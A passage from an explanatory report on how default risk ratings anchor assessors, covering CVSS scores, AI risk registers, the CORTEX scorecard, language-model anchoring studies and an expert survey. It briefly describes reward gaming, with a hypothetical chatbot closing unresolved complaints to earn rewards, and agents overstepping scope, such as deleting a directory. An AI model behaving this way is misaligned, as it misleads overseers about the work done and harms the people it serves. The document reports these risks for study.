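Suppose the insurer's likelihood scale goes up in factors of ten. "Rare" (1) means a chance below 0.1% a year, "unlikely" (2) is from 0.1% to 1%, "possible" (3) from 1% to 10%, and "likely" (4) from 10% upwards. "Frequent" (5) means the company expects at least one leak per chatbot each year. A risk exactly on a boundary goes into the higher category. For leaks, the vendor has pre-filled a likelihood of "rare", with 0.05% in mind, and a severity of 4.

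As before, three of the insurer's 30 chatbots leaked records last year. The assessor raises the rating to "unlikely" and writes a sentence to explain why. This probably feels like a real adjustment, and in a sense it is, because it raises the rated likelihood about tenfold. But the local evidence alone points to 10%, which is two steps higher still. The table uses 0.5% for a typical "unlikely" risk and a cost of $1 million for a leak.

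| | Likelihood per year | Category | Category × severity | Expected yearly loss per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | 0.05% | 1 | 4 | $500 |
| Assessor's rating | 0.5% | 2 | 8 | $5,000 |
| Justified if the default is worth 50 system-years | 3.8% | 3 | 12 | $38,000 |
| Justified if the default is worth 2 system-years | 9.4% | 3 | 12 | $94,000 |
| Local evidence alone | 10% | 4 | 16 | $100,000 |

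The two justified estimates use the same beta-distribution calculation as for the 2% default. "Unlikely" would be the right category only if the default rested on at least about 285 system-years of relevant experience, and readers can't tell from the word "rare" whether it does.

Category numbers make the assessor's error look small. If a reviewer used them to calculate the weight on the default, the result would be *w* = (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67. A default worth 50 system-years should get a weight of 0.625, so the assessor would seem to have weighted it almost correctly. With the probabilities, *w* is (10 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.05), or about 0.95, and the excess pull is about 0.33.

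Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the gap. The assessor's change doubled the score from 4 to 8, which looks decisive. Raising it to 16, as the local evidence suggests, would only double it again, although the likelihood would rise twentyfold.

A scale with wider categories can hide an underestimate entirely. On the UK government's scale, a likelihood of 1 means anything below 5%, so the vendor's 0.05% and the justified 3.8% both score 1. An assessor who kept the default score would have chosen the correct category, even though the justified likelihood is about 75 times the vendor's.

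The claim that assessors stop after one step because it feels like enough is an inference, since none of the studies cited here asked people to revise a rating already filled in on a matrix. Bonner and Majors gave auditors pre-filled five-point ratings but no matrix. Sutherland and colleagues did use matrices, but had participants compare risks rather than rate them.

Coarse categories could even help assessors move further from the default. An assessor typing a percentage might have raised 0.05% only to 0.08%, whereas the smallest increase possible on the matrix is a move to "unlikely". An experiment could test this by giving all assessors the same facts and default, then having some answer in categories and others in percentages.

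Until somebody runs it, adding the labels that helped Sutherland's participants is an easy precaution. On the insurer's scale, the labels would be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and an assessor who had moved a default from 1 to 10 would at least see that the local evidence supported 1,000.

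## Software vulnerability scores that organizations were meant to adjust

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws in software from 0 to 10. A software company or a public database publishes a score, and each organization that runs the software can then enter details of its own systems. A formula recalculates the score, whereas an assessor who changes a rating on a risk matrix has to decide how far to move it. CVSS is about twenty years old, so there is long experience of what organizations do with a default score when they are also given a way to adjust it.

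### What the publisher fills in and what it leaves to others

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out the scoring system's current version, 4.0. FIRST is a nonprofit that supports computer-security response teams. Three groups of fields, called metrics, determine the score.

The base metrics describe the flaw itself. Five cover how hard an attack is, such as whether the attacker can work over the internet or needs an account. Six cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems connected to it. The software's maker usually fills in the base metrics, because it knows the flaw best.

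The threat group has one field, exploit maturity. It records whether attackers have used the flaw or have ready-made tools for it, whether only demonstration code is public, or whether there are no reports of either.

The environmental metrics are specific to each organization. An organization uses some of them to rate how much it needs the affected system to stay confidential, accurate and available. It can use the others to override the publisher's base values, for instance if it keeps the system off the internet.

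FIRST recommends the threat and environmental metrics but doesn't require them. If an organization leaves them undefined, the formula uses the values in this table and still produces a complete score.

| Field left undefined | Value in the formula |
|---|---|
| Exploit maturity | "Attacked", the worst case |
| Need for confidentiality, integrity and availability | "High", meaning a loss would probably be catastrophic |
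| Local override of a base value | The publisher's base value |

The published score is therefore deliberately pessimistic, unlike the insurer's 2%, which was meant to be an estimate. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only 3% to 5% of published vulnerabilities have known exploits, or working methods of attack. A blank threat field therefore probably overstates the danger for about nineteen in twenty vulnerabilities.

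Organizations can also raise a score above the base score. FIRST gives the example of an organization that lets anyone use a function without logging in, although the function normally requires administrator rights. That organization should raise the score. Physical injury to people can affect the score only through the local fields, since a software maker may not know that a customer has connected its product to dangerous machinery.

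### One flaw from 9.3 to 6.4

Suppose the insurer runs a server with a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of it, without a password or any help from a user. The flaw's base score is 9.3. The table applies the values from FIRST's worked example to this server, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the insurer knows | Change to the metrics | Score | Severity |
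|---|---|---|---|
| Only the published score | None | 9.3 | Critical |
| A firewall blocks access from the internet | Attack vector: network to adjacent | 8.7 | High |
| An intrusion prevention system blocks this attack | Attack complexity: low to high | 7.7 | High |
| The server runs only at certain times | Attack requirements: none to present | 7.7 | High |
| Only administrators can reach the server | Privileges required: none to high | 7.3 | High |
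| Demonstration code is public, but nobody has reported an attack | Exploit maturity: undefined to proof-of-concept | 6.4 | Medium |

(FIRST's example labels the last change "Unproven", but the value in its calculation is proof-of-concept.)

Once everybody agrees on the facts, the calculator gives a definite answer to how far the score should move, which was missing for the insurer's chatbots. If an analyst knew all five facts but wrote down 8.5 by feel, the weight on the published score would be (8.5 − 6.4)/(9.3 − 6.4), or about 0.72, and all of it would be excess pull. But this benchmark only tests whether the analyst applied the scheme correctly. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk.

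Organizations can also adjust too much. FIRST has no list of which safeguards justify which changes, so the analyst decides whether a firewall is good enough to count. In the same guide, the 9.3 score falls to 0.1 after the analyst adds more safeguards and finds no reported exploit. Every scored example in the guide lowers the score, which would suit an organization that hopes to delay a repair. However, FIRST advises analysts to check that a safeguard works before they lower the score because of it.

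Version 4.0 also labels each score with the types of metrics used to calculate it. The 9.3 is a "CVSS-B" score, which uses base metrics alone, and the 6.4 is a "CVSS-BTE" score, which also includes threat and environmental metrics. Readers can at least tell from the label whether anyone has entered local information, which they can't do with the unlabeled ratings in most risk registers.

### How many organizations use the local fields

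Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD, thinks most organizations use the published score without adjusting it. They "tend to only rely on the base metrics", he said in *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, an article in README, a magazine run by a security company. He called this incorrect use of the system but gave no figure for how common it is.

A survey suggests that adjustment is more common. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work, conducted in the winter of 2020–21. Of these, 55% used at least one of the two optional scores in CVSS version 3.1 at work, and 70% wanted to.

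The 55% is probably too high for organizations in general. Participants were volunteers, many recruited through security mailing lists and news sites, and people who take part in a half-hour study of CVSS are likely to use it more carefully than most. The figure also includes people who used only the temporal score (the forerunner of the threat metric), which covers matters such as whether a patch exists. These people may have entered nothing about their own systems.

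Neither Turner nor Wunder and colleagues counted the share of vulnerabilities that receive a local score. Researchers could measure this from the logs of the software that companies use to track vulnerabilities, and could also count how often analysts open the local fields without changing them.

### Scores that look more exact than they are

Wunder and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different people give the same flaw the same score. They divided eight flaws into two sets of four, and each participant scored one set from short written descriptions.

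One flaw allowed a malicious PDF file to take over a computer through Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of participants classed the attack as local, because it happens when somebody opens the file in a program on the computer. The other 40% classed it as a network attack, because the file usually arrives over the internet. The official answer is local, which gives a score of 7.8. Changing only that answer to "network" raises the score to 8.8. About 40% of participants thought the flaw could do damage beyond Acrobat, and anyone who chose that answer as well as "network" would get 9.6, which is critical instead of high.

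Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Participants who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated earlier, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity category. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed category. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like random variation than a general change of mind.

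A published score may therefore depend on who calculated it and when. The reader sees only "7.8", one of 101 possible values, with no range around it. The decimal place comes from the formula and does not reflect how reliable the answers entered into it were. An organization that repairs a flaw scored 8.1 before one scored 7.8 may be acting on noise in the scoring.

Organizations should give a default less weight when it is noisy, but the local fields aren't designed for this. When an organization leaves an override undefined, the formula uses the publisher's value, even if it is wrong. The insurer could describe its own server correctly and still get a bad local score because the publisher had misjudged the flaw.

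Intuition can also influence a score calculated with a formula. One participant described arbitrarily choosing "physical" access to get a low score, because the result would otherwise have seemed too high. An analyst who believes the published score could similarly pick local values that keep the result close to it.

Published scores are probably more consistent than the survey results. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose fields that experts had called difficult. Participants also had less information about each flaw than they would at work, where colleagues often check the scores. But an earlier survey they cite, by Holm and Afridi, also found inconsistency. In that survey, on version 2, 38% of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's.

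Version 4.0 may have improved matters, because FIRST rewrote two of the three fields that Wunder and colleagues examined. It replaced the unpopular question about damage beyond the vulnerable component with separate ratings for each system. It also divided attacks that need a user's involvement into passive and active, with examples of both.

The survey measured disagreement between people who worked from descriptions, so it isn't evidence of anchoring. At work, about half of the participants search the internet or look up ratings of similar flaws when they are unsure, so they may well see a published score before choosing their own. If noisy judgments are easier to anchor, as one of the laboratory theories implies, these conditions favor anchoring. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey and showing half of the participants the official score first.

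### Fewer second opinions from the National Vulnerability Database

Until recently, NVD staff scored every vulnerability submitted to them, even if the submitter had already scored it. Users could therefore check the submitter's score against the NVD's.

In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, announced that this would stop. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The NVD's staff added scores and other details to a record of nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025 but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

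Under the new policy, the NVD still lists every vulnerability but gives priority in adding details to those that could do the most widespread harm. It labels the others "lowest priority" and has no schedule for adding details to them. It also no longer routinely calculates its own score when the submitter has supplied one. Users can email the NVD to ask for a score.

For many vulnerabilities, the only published score now comes from the submitter. That may be the company that made the software, which has the best information about the flaw but also a reason to prefer a low score. NIST points out that dropping the second score avoids duplicated work, but it also means users can no longer spot a doubtful score by seeing that two scores differ.

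Some low-priority vulnerabilities may have no published score if the submitter didn't provide one. Organizations will have to judge these flaws themselves or ignore them. Finding out which they do would show whether published scores have been replacing their own judgment or just filling in where they had none.

Under the National Vulnerability Database's rules, a vulnerability with no published details gets a 10.0, the maximum, so readers can't always tell from a score how little the scorer knew.

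### Reasons to leave a score alone that have nothing to do with anchoring

The growth in submissions suggests that organizations keep base scores because they have too many vulnerabilities to deal with. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey took a median of five minutes to score one vulnerability, so scoring 42,000 would take one person 3,500 hours, or about two working years. No organization runs all of the affected software, but a large one may run the same program on thousands of machines with different safeguards. FIRST considers careful analysis by hand impractical for organizations with tens of thousands of systems. If an organization kept a base score because nobody had time to make a local judgment, anchoring does not explain why the score went unchanged.

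FIRST's Dave Dugal argues in README that an organization can record a system's importance once and then apply it to every new vulnerability. It has to check other facts each time, such as whether its intrusion prevention system recognizes a particular attack.

Organizations also lack the data to enter local values. The insurer must know which of its machines run the software, where they are in its network and what protects them. FIRST admits that a typical asset database is far from complete or accurate, and under its rules "Not Defined" is the correct entry when information is missing. For an analyst who knows none of the five facts about the insurer's server, 9.3 is the right score and should get a weight of 1, while an analyst who knows all five should give it a weight of 0. Either analyst could have left an unadjusted 9.3 in the records.

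Contracts and regulations may matter too. If a customer's contract sets repair deadlines by the base score, calculating a score of 6.4 gives the insurer no extra time. The NVD refers to federal cybersecurity policies that rely on its data, and the only scores in that data are base scores. In its guide, FIRST urges regulators to consider more than the raw score and auditors to use the most complete score available, which suggests that some of them don't. None of this shows how many organizations are under a rule that names the base score.

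Even without such a rule, analysts may keep the published score to save effort, because lowering it may require documentation and a manager's approval. The auditors with pre-filled forms seem to have done the same.

These obstacles may have stopped at least 15% of the survey's participants from using an optional score, since 70% wanted to use one and 55% did. Wunder and colleagues say that the workplace determines whether people use these scores, so being convinced by the published number was probably not what stopped this group.

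To separate anchoring from other explanations, researchers could give analysts complete information about a system, enough time and no rule that favors the base score, then show the score to only half of them before they fill in the local fields. If anchoring occurred, analysts who had seen a 9.3 would choose more severe local values than those who had not, perhaps because they doubted that the firewall works. If they instead left fields undefined even though they knew the answers, that would suggest a default effect.

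### A scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is extending CVSS to AI agents, which pursue goals by using tools such as email or databases. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from 2026, starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds ten "risk amplification factors", a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary, lists how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use among the factors. Two companies using the same model could therefore get different scores if one lets it send payments and the other only lets it draft replies.

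OWASP also publishes a summary table of scores for ten core risks, including tool misuse and identity impersonation. These scores are much less specific than CVSS base scores, though an organization could easily treat them the same way. A CVSS base score describes one flaw in one product, while OWASP's "tool misuse" covers an agent that sends data to a fake storage service, one that calls an expensive tool in an endless loop, and one that deletes a whole directory after an instruction to clear a cache. A single score for all of these has to be based on some typical case, which the insurer's chatbots may not resemble.

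Using a score from the wrong kind of agent could affect whether a system launches, because OWASP's implementation guide includes release gates, the checks a system must pass before launch. The insurer would need to work through the factors itself to score its own chatbots, which takes far longer than copying a number from the summary table.

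## AI risk scorecards and registers that arrive already scored

An organization can adopt AI risk ratings before it has examined its own systems. OWASP publishes summary scores for AI agents, software companies sell other ratings, and a group of university researchers has published a complete scorecard. These ratings are more like the insurer's pre-filled 2% than last year's audit ratings or CVSS base scores are, but researchers know far less about how people use them.

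### What the commercial products contain

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to manage internal work, including AI governance. According to *Risk assessment methodologies*, its AI application comes with four default assessment methods. One can automatically class a new AI system as, for example, High or Low, based on its owner's description of its purpose, and later steps reuse the owner's answers. Another scores individual risks from their likelihood, their impact and the effectiveness of controls. ServiceNow therefore provides a method and an initial class, but no starting likelihoods. According to ServiceNow's *Risk assessment methodologies reference*, the methods are inactive at first, and customers should review each one before switching it on. ServiceNow also warns that the automatic class gives only early context and doesn't approve a system for use. Even so, an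 analyst who later scores the risks of a system labeled Low has already seen that label, which is an anchor.

In Aona's register template, the risk that an AI agent acts beyond its intended scope, for instance by sending messages without approval, has a likelihood of 3 ("roughly once a year") and an impact of 5. Their product is 15, which counts as High. Aona also suggests scores for the same risk with working controls. These are a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, which make the risk Medium.

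Seven of the 30 risks start out High, and none is still High after controls. A company that left every example in place would report no high residual risks without having tested any safeguards. Aona gives no incident counts or other data to support its ratings, so users can't work out how much weight to give them. The ratings also cluster, with 27 of the 30 starting likelihoods at 3 or 4 and none at 1. Thomas and colleagues found similar bunching in oil and gas matrices.

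### How CORTEX turns incidents into a score

The university researchers' scorecard is easier to examine because they published their formula. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) scored 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI.

The likelihood of each group, *L*, runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how its number of reported incidents ranks against those of the other groups. The impact, *I*, depends on how severe the harm is, who is exposed to it and what the legal consequences are. CORTEX then combines the two numbers:

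*U* = 1 − exp(−0.12 × *L* × *I*)

score = 0.4375 + 0.35 × *U*

The 0.12 is the paper's constant of 3 divided by 25, the largest possible product of *L* and *I*, and it reproduces the published scores. The 0.4375 comes from five settings that describe how an organization uses the system, such as how sensitive the setting is and how much risk remains after safeguards. Muhammad and colleagues chose values for a general-purpose public chatbot and weighted them:

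0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.4375

One of the 29 groups is "reinforcement misalignment", in which a system trained with rewards learns to earn them in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, if the insurer rewarded its chatbots for closing complaints, they might learn to close unresolved ones. The table compares this group with two others and shows what happens if an assessor raises its likelihood rating.

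| Vulnerability group | Incidents | *L* | *I* | *U* | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 57 | 5 | 5 | 0.950 | 0.770 | High |
| Reinforcement misalignment (default) | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.451 | 0.595 | Moderate |
| Reinforcement misalignment, likelihood raised to 2 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 0.699 | 0.682 | Moderate |
| Reinforcement misalignment, likelihood raised to 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0.835 | 0.730 | High |
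| Feedback loop abuse (default) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.438 | Low |

Discrimination (0.770) and misalignment (0.595) both have the maximum impact, so their scores differ only because of likelihood. The High tier starts at 0.70, and CORTEX recommends continuous monitoring and internal audits for risks in that tier. An assessor who thought the likelihood of misalignment should be 3 but raised it only from 1 to 2 would leave the risk in the Moderate tier.

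In Muhammad and colleagues' formula, the score rises more slowly when likelihood and impact are both high, although they write that it rises disproportionately for such risks. With an impact of 5, raising the likelihood from 1 to 2 adds 0.087 to the score, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.014. A one-step error in likelihood therefore changes the score about six times as much at the bottom of the scale, where the groups with the fewest incidents are.

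An organization can adapt the score to its circumstances by changing the five settings. With the values CORTEX recommends for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the constant rises from 0.4375 to 0.5625, and reinforcement misalignment scores 0.720, which is High. But the settings don't affect the likelihood, which stays at 1. If a new model is more likely to misbehave in this way than older ones, the assessor has to override the default likelihood directly.

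### Why a short record produces a low likelihood

Under the rule that Muhammad and colleagues describe, "low-frequency or emerging risks may score 1–2". That puts two different situations in the same category. A harm may have few reports because it is rare, even though many systems could have caused it for years, or because the systems that could cause it have only just come into use.

To tell these situations apart, an assessor needs to know how many systems were running and for how long. Suppose that the 57 discrimination incidents came from a million system-years of use and the 12 misalignment incidents from 10,000. With these invented usage figures, misalignment would be about 21 times as frequent per system-year, despite its lower likelihood score. An assessor can't tell from the AI Incident Database which is more frequent, because the database collects reports of failures but not records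 of all the systems that worked.

The kinds of AI that companies build also change quickly. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used a language model to sort AI products from the website Product Hunt by technology. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024, and 18% of the new ones from November 2024 to June 2026. New products on one website are a rough measure of use, but incidents from the earlier period can't be much of a guide to what agents do now.

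A likelihood calculated from ranks isn't a probability either. If every group had twice as many incidents next year, the ranks and likelihoods would stay the same. CORTEX's 1 also means something different from Aona's 1, which stands for an event that an organization doesn't expect within three years. An assessor who copied the number from the scorecard into the register would be claiming something that the incident counts don't support.

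"Feedback loop abuse" (for example, a system that learns from its users' reactions and shows them increasingly extreme material) has a likelihood (*L*) of 0, the bottom of the scale, although the researchers list three incidents. When *L* = 0, impact does not affect the score, which would be 0.438 whether the harm was trivial or catastrophic.

The published numbers don't fully follow the stated method. Muhammad and colleagues write that groups in the top quarter by frequency score 5. That would be about seven of the 29 groups, but only three have that score. Reinforcement misalignment and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) both have 12 incidents, yet the first gets a likelihood of 1 and the second a 2. The researchers say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents into the groups, but the counts in their table total 624. They also used two other incident trackers to adjust scores.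 This might explain some of the differences, but readers can't trace how.

Muhammad and colleagues nevertheless have a reasonable argument for starting from incidents. Laws and standards require organizations to manage AI risks, but don't help an engineer decide whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommender's declining accuracy. Reported incidents are failures of real systems, and a fixed scoring rule should give two organizations the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that incidents are underreported, that incident databases cover some regions and industries better than others, and that their own impact scores still depend heavily on expert judgment.

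Their argument is most convincing for harms like discrimination, which AI systems have caused for years and which journalists look for. Even a biased count is probably better than a number somebody made up for a template. The argument is much less convincing for harms from new capabilities. For those, an organization would do better to rely on tests of the model itself or on expert probabilities, such as those from a survey of 272 experts.

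### A simulated range that stays close to the default

CORTEX also simulates the uncertainty in its scores, which could have helped users spot poorly supported likelihoods. For ten of the groups, Muhammad and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for the inputs, recalculated the score each time, and reported the middle and upper end of the results. But they drew every likelihood from within 10% of its default, regardless of how well supported the default was.

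For reinforcement misalignment, which wasn't one of the ten, this method would vary the likelihood between 0.9 and 1.1. With everything else fixed, the score would run from 0.584 to 0.607. A likelihood of 3 would give a score of 0.730, far outside that range. The simulation can't show that the default is badly wrong, because it only tests values close to the default.

The range should also widen as the default score falls, because small counts are relatively less reliable than large ones, but it narrows. A default of 5 gets a margin of half a category on either side, and a default of 1 gets a tenth of a category. If incidents occur independently, chance alone makes a count vary by about its square root, which is 13% of the count for 57 incidents and 29% for 12. Feedback loop abuse has a default of zero, and 10% of zero is zero, so every simulated run assumed that this harm would not happen,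 despite three recorded incidents. The modest spread in its results came from the five settings.

A range like this could increase the influence of a default. If Tversky and Kahneman were right that people adjust too little from an anchor, an assessor who sees 0.584 to 0.607 may conclude that no value outside that range is acceptable. Nobody has tested this with CORTEX.

### Software that copies one answer into several assessments

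A default can spread within an organization after somebody has accepted it. Many companies must show that they comply with several laws and standards whose questions overlap, and some compliance software lets them answer a question once and reuse the answer everywhere. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in two EU-funded products for small businesses, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE.

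Both products store links between similar questions. If question A is linked to B and B to C, the software treats all three as a group. When a user answers one, the software copies the answer and its evidence to the others. A language model can also suggest new links, and each link a user accepts may increase the number of questions that the next answer is copied to. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an assistant that drafts answers to several similar questions and lets the user accept them all at once.

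Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a company that answers "Yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan as proof. The software copies the answer and the scan to three more questions across three sets of rules. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are unsupported.

They estimate the number of claims that depend on one answer as

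1 + *k* × (*F* − 1)

where *F* is the number of laws and standards and *k* is the average number of linked questions in each additional one. With *F* = 4 and *k* = 3, one answer becomes ten claims. Kekatos and colleagues call this an upper bound, because the real number depends on how many links a company's software contains.

Kekatos and colleagues also compared thirteen compliance tools on six features, including whether each copied answer needs its own sign-off and whether the software checks answers against monitoring data. They rated the three large enterprise products, one of them from ServiceNow, as moderately well protected. Their own two tools, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, came last. They explain that these tools give up some protection to save small businesses work. They inspected the code of their own tools but relied on public information for the other eleven.

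The comparison assesses how the tools are built, and the researchers say they did not measure user behavior. They propose ways to do so, such as checking how quickly people save favorable answers and how often one document supports many claims. Records from CYBERFORT's 43 organizations and 109 users could supply the data, but nobody has carried out the plan. The paper therefore shows that the software can multiply a mistake, but not how often this happens.

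The copied answers in these products are mostly "Yes", "No" or "Partial", not likelihoods. If software copied risk ratings the same way, the copies could look like independent confirmation. Suppose the insurer's assessor sees the 2% default in two registers, each apparently worth 50 system-years of evidence, and doesn't realize that one is a copy of the other. An assessor who counts them as 100 system-years would do the calculation correctly but give the default too much weight, getting an estimate of 5/130, or 3.8%, instead of the justified 5%.

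### Ratings that a language model suggests

A language model can produce a default score for any system, including one that no published scorecard covers. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reported that teams already use models to pre-fill AI impact assessments, but found little systematic evaluation of the practice.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports the most relevant experiment on suggested ratings, though it didn't concern risk. In this preregistered study, 410 crowdworkers labeled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. The auditors with pre-filled forms did work faster, so saving effort may explain less of the crowdworkers' behavior than of the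 auditors'.

The suggestions may have been good, but the study also found that the model appeared much more accurate when researchers graded it against labels that people had chosen with its help. An organization could make the same error by checking a default risk score against ratings from assessors who had already seen it. Their ratings would closely match the score partly because it had influenced them.

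Two other studies on AI risk tested suggested risks rather than scores. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners often put a model's suggestions straight into their privacy assessments, and some worried that the suggestions would bias their thinking. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the possible impacts of an AI system, with or without help from a model. The model's help improved the quality of assessments of a companion chatbot but did little for those of a system that allocates donor kidneys. They suspect that current models are less useful for subjects that require deep expertise. If the same is true of ratings, a model's suggested likelihood would be least reliable for the specialized systems that ordinary assessors find hardest to judge.

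### Language models are open to anchoring too

Models also shift their answers towards numbers they have seen, so an organization may not avoid anchoring by having a model review the default score instead of a person. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between them.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a situation closer to reviewing a default. They asked eight models to rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings than without this information. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and several models barely changed.

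The earlier score may not explain the whole drop. Describing one text as a revision lowered GPT-4.1's average rating from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding the earlier score and an attempt number lowered it to 4.36. The researchers also used only low earlier scores, so they couldn't check whether a high one would raise ratings.

On another text, GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score, though that score should have had no effect. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores removed this relationship, but its average rating still fell by 0.46 points, about as much as without the instruction. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop bigger.

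Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. This task is more like checking a register, because each message had a correct category and could come with a wrong one already attached. Another model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11% when it also saw the wrong category. When it was shown a wrong category for messages it had classified correctly on its own, it switched to that category 10% of the time. A warning did help here, cutting this to 4%. GPT-4.1 and the other models tested are older than today's best, which may be harder to mislead.

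A model's confidence seems to affect how susceptible it is to anchoring, as one theory of human anchoring would predict. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence were still susceptible to anchoring even when they were accurate, while models that were confident but wrong could resist it. A model that is unsure about an unfamiliar risk may therefore be a poor check on the default score.

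A score can also change the reasons a model gives. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models review 98 pieces of health research with and without the score that human experts had agreed on. The score made the models' ratings more accurate, and the models did not simply copy it. But it changed the arguments in their reviews, which covered the experts' praise more reliably than their criticism. The supplied score in that experiment was the best one available. If a default score is bad, the model could give an assessor a well-written justification for the wrong rating.

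Even without an anchor, a model's rating depends on how the user asks for it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that changing only the rating scale, for example its range, shifted five models' scores by an average of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved about 20% of the texts to a different category. Two vendors using the same model to fill in the same register could publish different default scores just because one asked for ratings from 1 to 5 and the other from 0 to 100.

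### The missing test on people who assess AI risks

The preprints of 2025 and 2026 seem to include no experiment comparing AI risk assessors who see different default scores, or no default scores. A journal or a company's internal research may contain one.

In the most closely related study, Tang and colleagues built a tool that finds past incidents similar to a new AI product and suggests how likely, harmful and urgent each risk is. Users can change these ratings. Twenty-one graduate students and researchers familiar with AI drew up plans for assessing a product, used the tool, and then revised their plans if they wished.

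Participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven qualities the researchers asked about, including rigor and confidence. They found the suggested ratings fairly useful, scoring them 3.76 on average. The tool recorded each change participants made to a rating, but Tang and colleagues don't report how far they moved the ratings. Even those records couldn't show what participants would have entered on their own, because everyone saw the suggestions.

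Some of the participants' remarks suggest that the incidents influenced them. One started from intuition and then decided that "these are real cases, so I should adjust my scores". Another said that having sources to cite made the decision "feel more defensible". Both reactions are sensible, but a list of five similar failures doesn't show how many similar products never failed, and an assessor who overlooked this could rate the risk too high. Incident records might raise ratings when people read about individual cases and lower them when a scorecard converts a short record into a likelihood score of 1.

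Researchers could test properly for anchoring by adapting Bonner and Majors' experiment with auditors. They would give AI risk assessors a file on a new model and a form in which the likelihood of reinforcement misalignment is prefilled as 1, prefilled as 3 or left blank. Deciding which score the file justifies would be harder than setting up the experiment.

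## A survey of 272 experts whose probabilities can become defaults

CORTEX gives misalignment a likelihood of 1 because its database holds few reports of it. An organization that distrusts a score based on so few reports can use expert opinion instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to systems that pursue their own goals. The researchers, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses.

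The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points given to a level stood for the probability that the risk would cause that level of harm over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. When several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*.

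Experts answered questions about two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new safeguards aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for six of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals where Saeri and colleagues report them in their main results.

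| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

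Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

### An average that few experts may share

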